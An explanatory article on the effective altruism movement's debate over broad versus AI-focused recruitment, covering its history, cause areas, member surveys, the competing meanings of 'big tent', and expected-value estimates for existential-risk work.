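# Big-tent or AI-focused recruitment in effective altruism under short AI timelines and high extinction risk

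## Effective altruism, AI risk and the people the movement recruits

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good, and acts on them. Its members disagree about whom it should recruit. Some think advanced AI may arrive within years and could end humanity, so EA should look mainly for people who will work on that danger. Others want EA to stay open to people concerned about malaria, factory farming or the next pandemic, because they think those problems matter as well or that a movement with many interests will handle AI better.

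A small group of Oxford philosophers and people from the charity world coined the name "effective altruism" in 2011, according to *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (2022). William MacAskill, the philosopher who led the group, later wrote two definitions with help from others in the movement. The 2016 version is a plain sentence about using evidence and reason to benefit others as much as possible. The 2018 version, meant for academic discussion, has two parts: researching how to maximise the good with a given unit of resources, and using that research to improve the world. It tentatively defines "the good" as welfare, meaning how well lives go for those who live them, and counts everyone's welfare impartially. Because the assumption is tentative, members can dispute it and remain members. Neither definition mentions malaria, animals or AI.

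### The causes, and why the choice stays open

In EA a *cause area* is a broad problem that people can work on. Members usually compare cause areas by how large the problem is, how much others neglect it and how far extra effort would help. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, applies these criteria to the main cause areas.

- **Global health and poverty.** Insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments of rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one.
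- **Animal welfare.** Nearly 10 billion land animals live and die in US factory farms every year. Advocacy against factory farming receives about $97 million, and pet shelters about $5 billion.
- **Biosecurity.** The US spends around $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and has spent around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism, though COVID-19 alone killed some 40 times as many people as terrorism did in 50 years.
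- **AI safety.** A few thousand researchers work on making AI systems follow human values, against hundreds of thousands or more who work on making them more powerful.

The same introduction warns that the movement's focus "could easily change". The best-known argument for taking that seriously is Helen Toner's *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*. Toner points out that feminists have an answer about whether men and women should be equal, and secularists have one about the role of the church in government, but people in EA share only a question: "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?" The causes they favour are best guesses, which ought to change when the evidence does. Toner concludes that when a thoughtful newcomer favours a different cause, members should ask about it and can honestly say that they would like to be persuaded.

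Toner's description of EA as a question is a little too simple. A commenter replied that the question comes with a method (impartiality, openness to all options, humility, reliance on evidence), and Toner agreed that she should have included it. James Fodor's *Effective altruism is an ideology not just a question* (2019) disputes her claim, arguing that EA is also an ideology. Toner's essay describes what members aspire to better than how they behave, and she said she had not meant it as a formal definition.

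This aspiration is called *cause-neutrality*, which means choosing a cause by how much good one could do by working on it, without prior attachment to it. A cause-neutral person may compare all the options, conclude that one would do far more good than the rest, and focus on it. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains the organisation's turn towards AI in this way. Both camps in the recruitment dispute can therefore claim to be cause-neutral, and appeals to the principle alone will not settle it.

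### How people come in

*Community building* is EA's term for recruiting people and keeping them engaged. EA is small for the attention it gets, so a few hundred recruits in one field can change the movement's make-up. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* cites a 2019 estimate of about 2,300 highly engaged members in a community of between 4,700 and 10,000.

The oldest channel is the giving pledge. In 2009 Toby Ord, MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise a substantial share of their income to effective charities. Ord had calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for around £24, so an academic living modestly could pay for about 42,000 cures over a lifetime. Sixty-four people joined in the first year. More than 11,000 have now pledged 10% of their income, according to the movement's home page, *Find the best ways to help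 others*.

MacAskill and Ben Todd then started 80,000 Hours in 2011, named for the approximate length of a career, to help people do good through their work. It publishes guides and a podcast, runs a job board and advises people one to one. The same year, the two projects needed a legal parent organisation, and 17 members voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to the EA Forum history, nobody meant the centre to have a public presence, but the whole movement became known as effective altruism. The centre now focuses on community building, including conferences and support for local groups.

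Student and city groups do much of EA's face-to-face recruiting. They hold talks and discussions and often take newcomers through an introductory course. The standard online version is free, lasts eight weeks and puts people in small cohorts. Conferences connect people who want to get more involved with possible colleagues and employers. Much recruitment is less organised. Members most often come to EA through friends and acquaintances, with 80,000 Hours close behind, and a little under half first heard of EA without any outreach from the movement.

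People who take a giving pledge can keep almost any job and redirect their donations the next year. Following career advice can take years of training and work, usually in one field. In its early days EA encouraged *earning to give*, taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Its central organisations played this down from around 2015. According to the EA Forum history, they did so because billionaires had committed large sums, which left skilled people scarcer than money, and because interest was moving towards AI safety, where funding gaps were small and the need for technical talent was large. If AI safety is short of people rather than money, a dispute about priorities within EA quickly becomes a dispute about recruitment.

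### How AI became a leading cause

**Artificial general intelligence** (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a human expert. **AI timelines** are estimates of when AGI or a comparable threshold will be reached, and "short" usually means within about ten years. An **AI takeover** means that AI systems gain control over the world and people cannot take it back. *Effective altruism in depth* compares humanity's position after a takeover to that of chimpanzees today. An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A takeover could cause either, as could other events, such as an engineered pandemic.

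The fifth term, *longtermism*, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It makes existential risk matter far more, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks it could kill everyone alive does not need longtermism to be worried, as a reader commented under Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. In practice, though, concern about AI risk and support for longtermism go together. The survey team replied that respondents who rate AI risk highly want to give almost twice as large a share of EA's resources to longtermist causes.

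Some effective altruists worried about AI risk from the start, but it was a minority interest with a somewhat odd reputation. It entered the movement largely through the rationality community, the bloggers and readers around the website LessWrong who worried early about AI with the wrong goals. Charity evaluators kept their distance from it. Notes published by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, list conversations on the subject from February 2011 onwards and a 2013 meeting with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the advisers at that meeting.

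In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines more capable than people could escape human control. Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk cited it. *Lessons for building up a cause* agrees that the book brought the problem to wide attention, but criticizes the popular history for leaving out years of groundwork by the EA and rationality communities.

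Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and a leading figure at Open Philanthropy, was a more important convert than most because he helped direct a fortune. He first met the idea of AI risk in 2007, but he doubted the danger was real because so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned. He guessed that the experts had good reasons and were not bothering to explain them. After getting to know AI researchers better, Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. The silence he had taken for informed dismissal was mostly neglect. This removed an objection to working on AI risk and showed that the cause was neglected, which effective altruists count in a cause's favour. It did not show that the risk was high, and Karnofsky added that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

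Surveys of members show a shift toward AI risk. In 2014, when respondents could tick several causes, 71% supported global poverty and 54% ticked at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (short for existential risk). By 2019, 22% said they had switched to the long-term future or existential risk since joining. In the 2024 survey, Pedersen and Moss found AI risk and global health level at the top, with about 70% of some 1,850 respondents rating each at or near top priority. AI risk was a top priority for 35% and global health for 30%. The questions changed between 2014 and 2024, so the percentages are not directly comparable across the whole period, but the later surveys used a common scale, on which AI risk rose steadily.

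Events outside the movement pushed in the same direction. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2023 as the year when more people came to expect AGI soon, calls for a pause in AI development multiplied, and governments held their first AI safety summit. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade.

Members who are more involved in EA also care more about AI. In the 2024 survey, they wanted 38.9% of EA's resources to go to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among less involved members, who preferred to spend on people alive today. People may come to worry about AI as they learn more, or those who never share the worry may leave. A single survey isn't enough to tell which. This matters for recruitment because, if people are leaving, the movement can narrow without anyone deciding that it should.

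Even so, AI has not displaced other causes. On average, respondents wanted about 37% of spending to go to causes that help people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. AI is the first choice of about a third of EA's members, so a recruiter who presented EA as an AI movement would leave out the first choice of most of them.

### Nobody sets the policy

Effective altruism has no chief executive, membership roll or vote, so no single body sets recruitment policy for the whole movement. Nobody owns the name, and anyone can start a group or a charity that uses it. The Centre for Effective Altruism has said that it neither has nor wants control over the community.

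Power in the movement is still far from evenly spread because a few donors have supplied much of the money. The largest funder by a wide margin is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of the debate predates the change and uses the old name. The organization began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It has helped the couple give away over $4 billion across many causes and has funded AI safety since 2015. It has also supplied most of the money for community building in EA. A rival source of funding, Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, disappeared in late 2022 when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, collapsed.

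EA's recruiting policy is the sum of choices such as what an organiser says to a first-year student, which guests a podcast invites and which jobs an adviser recommends. A large funder can decide which groups have paid staff, but it does not make these choices. The people who do are short of time and money, so work on one cause leaves less of both for others. An evening spent on a course about AI safety cannot be spent on one about global health, and 80,000 Hours gave lack of capacity as a reason for concentrating its new work on AI.

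Advice that is right for a careers organisation with a technical audience may be wrong for the only EA group at a university. One organisation can specialise in AI with little harm if others cover the remaining causes. But if most organisations specialise in AI, each for good reasons of its own, newcomers will find a movement focused on AI even though nobody chose that outcome.

### The question

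People who do outreach for EA have limited time and money to divide between finding recruits for AI safety and finding people who will choose a cause for themselves. How they should divide it depends on two estimates that discussions often treat as one: how soon AGI will come, and how likely it is to be catastrophic. 80,000 Hours, for example, mentions both in a single line when it lists reasons why people might reject its strategy. But someone can expect AGI within five years and put the chance of disaster at 1%, or expect it in 2060 and put the chance at 40%. The date mainly affects whether a person recruited today will be ready in time to help. The probability of catastrophe affects how much there is to prevent, and what becomes of the good done in other causes. If AGI is near but the risk is low, people have reason to prepare for upheaval but only a weak reason to turn away a student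 who cares about malaria. If the risk is high but AGI is far off, AI safety is important, but there are still decades in which to build a broad movement. The case for focused recruitment is most urgent when AGI is both near and dangerous, and even then it depends on new recruits still being able to change the outcome.

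## What "big tent" and "focused recruitment" mean

*Focused recruitment* means seeking people mainly for one cause, which in this dispute is reducing the risks from advanced AI. Its usual opposite is a *big tent*, a movement that welcomes a wide range of views and causes. Members of EA have used "big tent" in conflicting ways, so a person can support a big tent in one sense and oppose it in the others. Some mean a movement with many opinions, some mean one with many people, and others mean one that would help donors pursue any value they like.

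### Freeman's big tent

In May 2022, MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism that was likely to introduce many people to EA. Luke Freeman (2022), in *"Big tent" effective altruism is very important (particularly right now)*, warned that their first impressions would be hard to change. Freeman was a leader at Giving What We Can, one of the places where newcomers first meet the movement. He wanted them to find people who shared a commitment to using reason and evidence to do the most good, rather than people who seemed dedicated to a particular set of conclusions. Like Toner, he wanted members to present EA as a question.

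Freeman thought this mattered even to a recruiter who wants only a few highly skilled people, because people are less likely to act on ideas that their family and friends find strange. In one example, a student tells their parents about a fellowship in AI policy, and the parents look up effective altruism, like what they find and donate.

His main evidence was a conversation with someone who had recently taken the Giving What We Can pledge and begun helping to run a local group. This person left an EAGx, a regional EA conference, feeling "discouraged and embarrassed", and the experience "poisoned" their interest in EA. They felt that they earned too little for earning to give, and that they did not belong without a job working directly on a major problem or a plan to get one.

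The story is a good argument for treating newcomers better, but it has little to do with the range of causes. The new member complained about money and commitment, and could have made the same complaint about a movement devoted entirely to malaria. Jamie Harris, a commenter, could not find any real evidence or argument for the post's main claims. This criticism is fair about the lack of evidence, though harsh on the post's point about families.

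Freeman's post defends breadth, but it also suggests deliberately developing EA's subfields without the "effective altruism" brand. He objected to telling newcomers that EA is an open question and then giving them the answer, so a course on AI safety under its own name would fit his advice.

### Kwa's objection

Thomas Kwa, who had done community building at two universities, replied to Freeman that a big tent would require a lot of resources. He took the phrase to mean devoting more resources to people who were "less elite" and less committed to maximising their impact. He thought some of them would do a great deal of good, but that their average impact would be lower. He argued that EA had few people able to do community building, and that serving a wider audience would leave them less time for top universities, 80,000 Hours and workshops that help committed people change careers. His argument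 is about *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative given up.

Kwa was also uneasy about Freeman's call to celebrate every good action, and gave donating blood as an example. Another commenter defended blood donation, valuing it at 1/200 of a year of healthy life. Kwa replied that giving about $100 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, could buy a full year of healthy life, so giving blood was worth about 50 cents. He did not want to shun people who gave blood, but he thought lavish praise would mislead them about how much good they had done.

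Freeman replied that by "big tent" he meant "encouraging and showcasing the diversity that exists within the community", and that he had not been asking for greater reach. Kwa said this cleared up a lot and added a note to his comment saying he had read "big tent" as "big movement". Freeman added a definition to the top of his post, saying that a big tent encourages "a broad spectrum of views among its members".

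Kwa's point about tradeoffs still applies after this clarification, because welcoming many views can take time too. Treating people who disagree well takes little extra time, but doing separate work on each cause can take a lot. Another commenter, Sophia, described a sceptic who comes to a local group and uses EA's own criteria to argue for an unfamiliar cause. An organiser can dismiss the sceptic, pretend to agree, or praise the reasoning and push back where it is weak. The last response takes some skill but hardly any extra time, whereas researching and writing about the sceptic's cause would take much more. 80,000 Hours made a similar distinction when it shifted its focus towards AI in 2025. Its staff thought that they could keep listing other jobs on the job board without losing much AI work, but that every article on another subject would displace one on AGI.

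### Which values belong in the tent

The philosopher Amy Berg used "big tent" in a much wider sense in *Effective Altruism: How Big Should the Tent Be?* (2018), four years before Freeman's post. In her little tent, giving must effectively promote the impartial good, which does not depend on what the giver cares about. In her big tent, it need only effectively promote some value that the giver holds, such as art or community.

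Berg tests the big tent on a series of donors who care about reproductive health. Anne gives to charities that secure care for very poor women in developing countries. Beatriz gives to charities in the United States, where few women are as poor. Chuck supports his sister's organisation, which improves already adequate care in a wealthy community. All three choose effective ways to promote something they value, so a big-tent movement that praises Anne has no grounds for criticising Chuck. It can still reject Dahlia, who gives to make people suffer, and Evelyn, who donates after hearing an upsetting news story without checking what the charity achieves.

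Berg concludes that such a movement would be little more than a "cheerleader" for giving sensibly to whatever one likes, and that EA must stay a little tent to remain distinct. She leaves open whether EA is right to put the impartial good first, since critics may reasonably think personal commitments matter too.

Freeman's big tent fits largely inside Berg's little tent. Berg's little tent includes both GiveWell, which mostly recommends charities that help people, and Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals. She groups them because they share an aim and may disagree only about how to calculate what achieves it. By the same reasoning, the little tent includes both a member who works on AI and one who works on malaria, if they chose differently because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Berg's argument for a little tent therefore doesn't support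 recruiting only to AI.

Some disagreements within EA are about values, however, such as how much animals or people not yet born should count. Berg considers a medium tent for these disagreements, in which members all promote the impartial good but disagree about what it includes, though she is doubtful about it. Her example is Francis, who believes people have moral duties only to other humans and donates to a famine charity that hands out factory-farmed meat. A member who cares about animals could think his gift does serious harm. Berg argues that once the movement admits Francis, it is hard to say which value systems it should keep out. The difficulty is real, but members already live with it, since longtermists share the movement with people who would rather help those alive today.

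Berg also discusses a big tent adopted for little-tent reasons, in which EA would encourage every kind of giving in the hope of later winning donors over to the most effective charities. Donors would feel manipulated if they discovered that members had hidden this hope. Members who were open about it might sound condescending, and people may not be eager to give after hearing that their favourite charity is second-rate. Berg doubts that either approach would work, and says both are only strategies for promoting the impartial good.

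### Tents inside tents

Both meanings came up in March 2025, in the comments under 80,000 Hours' announcement of its shift towards AI. A commenter named Denkenberger described four sizes of tent. The big tent applies EA's techniques to any charity, the middle-sized tent holds EA's usual causes, the small tent holds only global catastrophic risks and longtermism, and the very small tent holds only AI. Mo Putera replied that "big tent" had originally meant a broad set of views and suggested that the meaning had drifted. Denkenberger answered that the usage came from an earlier academic article. Berg's paper fits that description and is older than Freeman's post, so if the meaning drifted, it may have drifted in the opposite direction.

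Denkenberger's scheme shows that a movement can narrow in stages. An organisation could stop covering global health and still recruit people to prevent pandemics and nuclear war. Some positions also fall between the tents. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wants EA to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, which is broader than AI safety.

But the scheme leaves out people who join AI safety without joining EA. A machine-learning researcher may worry about losing control of AI systems but have no interest in comparing charities. Recruiting such people is *field-building*, which brings people into one field whether or not they share EA's ideas. An organisation can do field-building without making EA narrower, provided it doesn't take too many organisers away from other work.

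### The separate case for size

None of these tents has to be large. David Manheim argued for a much larger movement in *Making Effective Altruism Enormous* (2022). He estimated that at most 10,000 people strongly embraced EA and called the movement at least three orders of magnitude too small, which implies it should have at least 10 million people. Most would keep ordinary jobs and give perhaps 10% of their income. Manheim expected the number of causes to grow with the number of donors, because once donors had paid to save every life that could be saved for $10,000, they would have to look for more expensive ways to help.

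More people would also bring skills that suit different problems. Manheim pointed out that a petroleum engineer who retrained in AI safety would be risking a career for a small chance of being useful, but could probably do good in geothermal energy. He was also willing to go well beyond EA's usual causes, and was happy to help people who already donate to American schools do so more effectively, though he would be appalled if GiveWell made American education a top global priority. This position is close to the big tent that Berg rejected.

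A commenter on Manheim's post objected that mass outreach makes most sense for causes that need donations, and that the more someone prioritises the long-term future, the more they will want to recruit people with particular skills. Manheim replied that a more accepting movement would find skilled people more easily. Neither offered figures, but the objection is strong for AI safety, which is short of skilled people. Patrick Gruban, commenting on Freeman's post, could imagine EA reaching between 10 and 100 million people, but did not expect millions of people working on longtermist causes to do better than thousands.

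Growth on this scale could also take a long time. Max Dalton, then head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, commented on Freeman's post that EA should grow cautiously, by perhaps 30% a year, because it is hard to build a large community that reasons well. At that rate, 10,000 people would become 10 million in about 26 years. Someone who expects AGI within ten years would have little reason to wait for a movement of that size.

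The pursuit of growth may even reduce the range of views in a movement. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026) describes CEA's grants to local groups between 2018 and 2021, which hbesceli managed. CEA judged groups mainly by whether they could point to members who had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs. Organisers who wanted more funding therefore had a reason to steer people towards careers that CEA would recognise, even during supposedly open-ended career advice. hbesceli admits that it is difficult to tell how much this changed what organisers did.

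### Four separate choices

Dalton complained that Freeman had run several questions together, including how fast EA should grow, how welcoming it should be and how hard members should press others to act. Much of the confusion goes away if one asks four things about any group that recruits:

- Which causes does it cover?
- How many people does it want?
- What does someone need in order to join?
- What do newcomers hear first?

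People can agree about one of these and disagree about another. Nearly all the respondents quoted in *update on cause area focus working group* wanted Open Philanthropy to fund promising AI safety movement-building generously, but they were divided over whether the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) should keep presenting its main conferences as being about effective altruism. CEA has since called its approach *principles-first*, meaning that it recruits people to EA's way of choosing causes and treats EA as bigger than any one cause. It still has to decide which causes get more attention, as it acknowledges when explaining the approach.

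Four examples show how the answers can combine. The first, second and fourth are simplified cases, and the third resembles 80,000 Hours before 2025.

| Group | Causes | People | Entry | First message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student AI safety group | AI only | As many as are interested | Any student | Advanced AI could be dangerous |
| EA course that opens with extinction risk | Many | As many as tutors can teach | Anyone | Humanity could die out |
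| Careers adviser that ranks AI first | Many | Many readers, fewer people advised | Open website, application for advice | Your career can do a lot of good |
| Invitation-only discussion group | All | A dozen | Members choose | How should we compare causes? |

The student AI safety group is focused, but whether it narrows EA depends on what happens to the campus EA group. Students gain an option if the EA group continues to meet, but they may lose the place where they would have heard about other causes if its only capable organiser leaves to run the AI safety group.

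The course is harder to classify. Its syllabus covers many causes, but the first week is about extinction, so a student who drops out after that week learns only about extinction. Some members defend this opening as the quickest way to show newcomers why AI matters. By Freeman's standard, the classification depends on how tutors treat students who remain unconvinced. The course can still present EA as a question if tutors take these students' objections seriously and teach the later weeks on poverty and animals with equal care, but it is focused recruitment if those weeks are only there to make it look balanced.

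80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016 while continuing to publish on other causes. In comments on its 2025 announcement, Rockwell mourned the end of its "big-tent" strategy, while Denkenberger thought it had largely moved into the small tent years earlier. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Rockwell was thinking of the range of causes it covered and Denkenberger of how much weight it gave them. An adviser who thinks one problem is the most pressing should say so, and can still help a reader who disagrees. The ranking stayed the same in 2025, but the organisation became much less willing to produce new work on subjects unrelated to AI.

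The invitation-only group has the widest range of causes and the fewest members. It could be a big tent in Freeman's sense if its members hold varied views, though most people would call it exclusive.

### Focused does not mean elite

An AI-focused movement could be much larger than EA. Freeman first suggested that a movement built around conclusions would be smaller than one built around a question. The commenter T3t doubted this, because many movements with fixed conclusions have grown large quickly and few have grown large by reasoning carefully. Dalton agreed, and Freeman then accepted that a movement for AI safety or animal welfare could grow much bigger and much faster than one devoted to EA's question. Sophia suggested that conclusions might spread faster at first, because they are easier to explain and act on, but that a method may win more people in the end, as the scientific method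 did.

Dalton gave the example of people who donate wherever GiveWell and similar organisations recommend, a movement with a narrow task and a low standard of entry. They would not need to master the reasoning behind the recommendations, so he thought their number could more than triple every year. If it tripled every year, the thousandfold growth Manheim wanted would take a little over six years.

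He did not think this would work for AI safety, which he called *pre-paradigmatic*, meaning that researchers have not yet settled on the basic questions and methods. Newcomers cannot just follow instructions when experts disagree about what those should be. That is a good reason for research programmes to be selective, but a much weaker reason for public campaigns to be. A campaign for AI regulation can use anyone willing to write to a legislator, and it may work on no other cause.

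Kwa's argument from opportunity cost doesn't favour AI over other causes either. His list of better uses for organisers' time included both an AI safety course at Cambridge and 80,000 Hours, which then covered many problems. He was defending high standards for recruits, whatever cause they went on to work on. A biosecurity programme that needs experienced virologists has the same reason to be selective as an AI programme that needs experienced engineers.

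## The argument for recruiting people directly to existential risk

The argument for focused recruitment has five premises:

1. There is a substantial risk that AI, or another new technology, will cause an existential catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe may come soon.
3. More people working on the risk can reduce it.
4. An hour spent recruiting people directly to that work brings in more of them than an hour spent recruiting people to EA.
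5. Recruiters have few hours, and those they spend on one kind of recruiting they cannot spend on the other.

Someone who accepts all five premises, and who mainly wants to reduce existential risk, should move effort from recruiting for EA to recruiting for existential risk. They should stop when another hour would be equally useful for either kind of recruiting, which may be long before EA recruiting ends. Someone who cares as much about malaria as about existential risk needs a further reason to agree, because none of the premises compares existential risk with other causes. The argument also assumes that people recruited directly are as good at the work as people who come in through EA.

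The next two sections discuss how soon a catastrophe may come and how a high risk affects the value of other causes. The argument's supporters give less attention to the claims that having more people helps and that direct recruiting finds more of them, and both claims need more evidence.

### Two probabilities instead of moral philosophy

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, thought that introductions to EA contained too much moral philosophy. Newcomers heard that future people count as much as present ones, and only later that AI might kill everybody. In *Post 45* (Nanda, February 2022), he proposed starting with the claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. He thought these claims were enough to justify most of what EA asks people to do.

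Nanda's reason was that both claims sound strange, and a sensible newcomer will doubt them. Each additional claim is another chance to lose the listener, so he thought a recruiter should drop the unnecessary ones and spend the time defending the rest. He used himself as an example of someone who did not need the philosophy. He doubted utilitarianism, cared more about people alive now than about distant generations, and did not really think of himself as a longtermist, but he worked full-time on AI safety.

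Nanda argued that nothing makes human intelligence the upper limit, and that people can probably improve on the human brain, which evolved while energy was scarce and heads had to fit through birth canals. He also argued that it is hard to give an AI system exactly the right goal. A system with the wrong goal could have a reason to seek power if it was superhuman at some important tasks, could make and carry out plans, and understood what power over people would allow it to do. Nanda thought this argument was far from certain. His own estimate of the chance of extinction was probably 10–20%, but he used 1% because it was easier to defend.

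He had thought much less about biology. He argued that COVID-19 could have had the 30% fatality rate of smallpox, that some laboratories try to make dangerous bird flu spread between people, and that an engineered pathogen could be worse than either. He found it hard to see how a disease would kill everyone, including people in bunkers and submarines, but thought that one that killed 99% of people might lead to extinction.

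A newcomer could accept both probabilities and still not want to spend a career on preventing a catastrophe that may never happen. Nanda answered that people already expect bridges and planes to fail far less often than one time in a thousand. That is a good reason for a society to spend more on safety, but it doesn't show how much safer the world would be if one more person joined the effort.

Two months later, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) objected in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* to explaining AI risk in terms of people living in the year 30,000. He cited a forecast that gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, early enough that it could kill his readers and everyone they knew. He thought that emphasizing this threat would get people's attention more effectively and move the argument on to whether the danger was real, which he saw as the most important question to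 settle.

Alexander also argued that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagree about what to do. To produce a disagreement, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and having a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and only concern for later generations would favor preventing the war. He didn't think anyone faces such a choice. He also calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. He thought $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than that, though he didn't show that it could.

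### Zabel's search for different recruits

Nanda and Alexander wanted to persuade newcomers with fewer premises. Claire Zabel, who led the team at Open Philanthropy that funded longtermist community building, also hoped for different newcomers. She wrote *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023) as a memo for a retreat in July 2022 and published it in June 2023 as her own hypothesis, not her employer's position. She argued that neither effective altruism nor longtermism was still a *crux*, meaning a question on which the decision to work on existential risk depends.

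Many of Zabel's colleagues had come to EA first, then to longtermism and then to existential risk, and they recruited others along the same route. She asked what they would do if they woke up with no memory of that route and learned that a catastrophe might be near. She thought they would tell people that a small group was doing reckless things with technology that might kill them and their families, and that it would be good and noble to prevent this. She doubted they would start by teaching people a demanding philosophy that the work doesn't require.

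She thought the case for this approach would have looked much weaker ten years earlier. Since then, AI had visibly improved, more credible people had argued for concern, and COVID-19 had made a man-made pandemic easier to imagine. COVID-19 had also shown that respected institutions could handle a disaster badly.

Zabel worried most about people who hear the case for EA, seem to agree, and then do something that excites them more. Some may find EA too utilitarian or too abstract, or may not want to be seen as do-gooders. She pointed out that people with no interest in EA do much of the good in global health and farm animal welfare, and saw no reason why existential risk should be different. People who had joined through EA were also poorly placed to notice the drawbacks of recruiting this way, because they tended to assume that what convinced them would convince others and they enjoyed the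 company of people like themselves.

Her second set of reasons concerned EA itself. A researcher who wants to discuss insect suffering freely and an adviser who needs to look respectable in Washington hinder each other when they share a movement. Some members who worked on global health or animals felt that existential risk was taking over their conferences and hurting their reputations, so more separation might help both sides.

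She wanted more courses, groups, events and individual conversations about existential risk, but was unsure about large new institutions that would compete with EA's own, such as a forum for existential risk. She disagreed with the idea that nobody should recruit for EA, and guessed that "a medium-sized reallocation" would be good to try for a few years.

### How much one more person helps

Suppose that 10,000 extra workers cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each reduces the risk by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, this is worth 8,000 *expected* lives, which is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the probability of making the difference. If the workers cut the risk by only a hundredth as much, each would still save 80 expected lives on average.

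In general, the expected lives saved per worker are *N* × *p* × *f* ÷ *W*, where *N* is the number of people alive, *p* is the risk without the extra workers, *f* is the share of that risk they remove, and *W* is the number of extra workers. Nanda's pitch gives a value for *p* but not for *f*. The table again assumes 10,000 workers and uses invented values for *p* and *f*.

| Risk without the extra workers | Share of it they remove | Expected lives per worker |
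|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 800 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 80 |
| 1% | 1% | 80 |

At $5,500 per life, a donor who gave bednet charities $11,000 a year for 40 years would save 80 lives. Saving 8,000 would take $44 million. Many well-paid professionals could therefore match the impact at the bottom of the table by earning and giving, but hardly anyone could match the impact at the top.

The formula gives an average, but a recruiter needs to know what the next person would add. If every doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk, a person who joins a field of 1,000 removes about ten times as much as one who joins a field of 10,000.

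Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, put figures on the argument because he suspected that it was too convenient for existential risk to come out on top whether or not future people matter. He started with an 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%, and assumed that the spending would last 30 years, that the total risk was 10%, and that the 1% was a share of that risk. The $3 billion would then reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, equivalent to saving 8 million lives at $375 each. His rough figure for animal welfare was the equivalent of $450 per human life, and GiveWell's figure for global health was $4,500.

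AI risk looks most cost-effective on these figures, but Lifland thought that many of them could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. If spending on AI risk did a hundredth as much good as he assumed, saving a life would cost $37,500, more than eight times GiveWell's figure. Estimates for biological risk already differ by about that much. A published estimate implied $104,167 per life, but Lifland used $1,000 because its authors had called it conservative and because the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics. He concluded that people may have to care about future generations to put existential risk far ahead of everything else.

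Alexander replied that ordinary people wouldn't compare costs per life if they had to choose between keeping their families from dying and getting bigger cages for chickens. He is probably right about what persuades people, but the recruiter also needs to know whether the person would do more good in the new job, and the costs matter for that.

Later estimates are no closer together. In the comments on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a commenter who had co-written a paper on catastrophic risk gave $9,000 per present life saved as one of his more optimistic figures. Another replied that the cost would be $325 per life even if cutting the risk by one percentage point took $26 billion, the price of a second Manhattan Project. The first commenter accepted that such calculations are partly guesswork, because there is little evidence about how much any project reduces the risk.

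Recruiting more people could also do harm. Commenters on Nanda's post pointed out that some people in both fields think careless work makes things worse, and that newcomers can't easily tell which projects are safe. Lifland wasn't sure that past work on AI risk, apart from field-building, had done more good than harm. MacAskill wrote in a 2022 reply to Alexander that recruiting could backfire if people who learn how powerful AI could be decide that the benefits to them are worth the risk and try to build it faster.

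Some additional people would probably still help, since few researchers work on making AI safe. But how much they would help is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred. Raising an estimate of the risk from 5% to 20% changes the expected benefit of recruiting them by a factor of four, so recruiters who argue mainly about the probability are addressing the smaller uncertainty.

### Which route finds more people

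Zabel gave no figures for how many people each kind of recruiting had brought into useful work or how much effort each had taken, so the two can't be compared on her evidence. She also reported, against her own argument, that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come in through EA, even given how much recruiting EA had done, and that she knew of relatively few who had taken up full-time work on AI or biological risk because of the existential-risk message alone. By 2023 she thought the second observation had become less true.

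The observation is hard to interpret because most recruiters had been using the EA message. If nine-tenths of the effort goes into one route, nine-tenths of the recruits will come through it even when both routes work equally well. Zabel tried to allow for this, but relied on memory and had no count.

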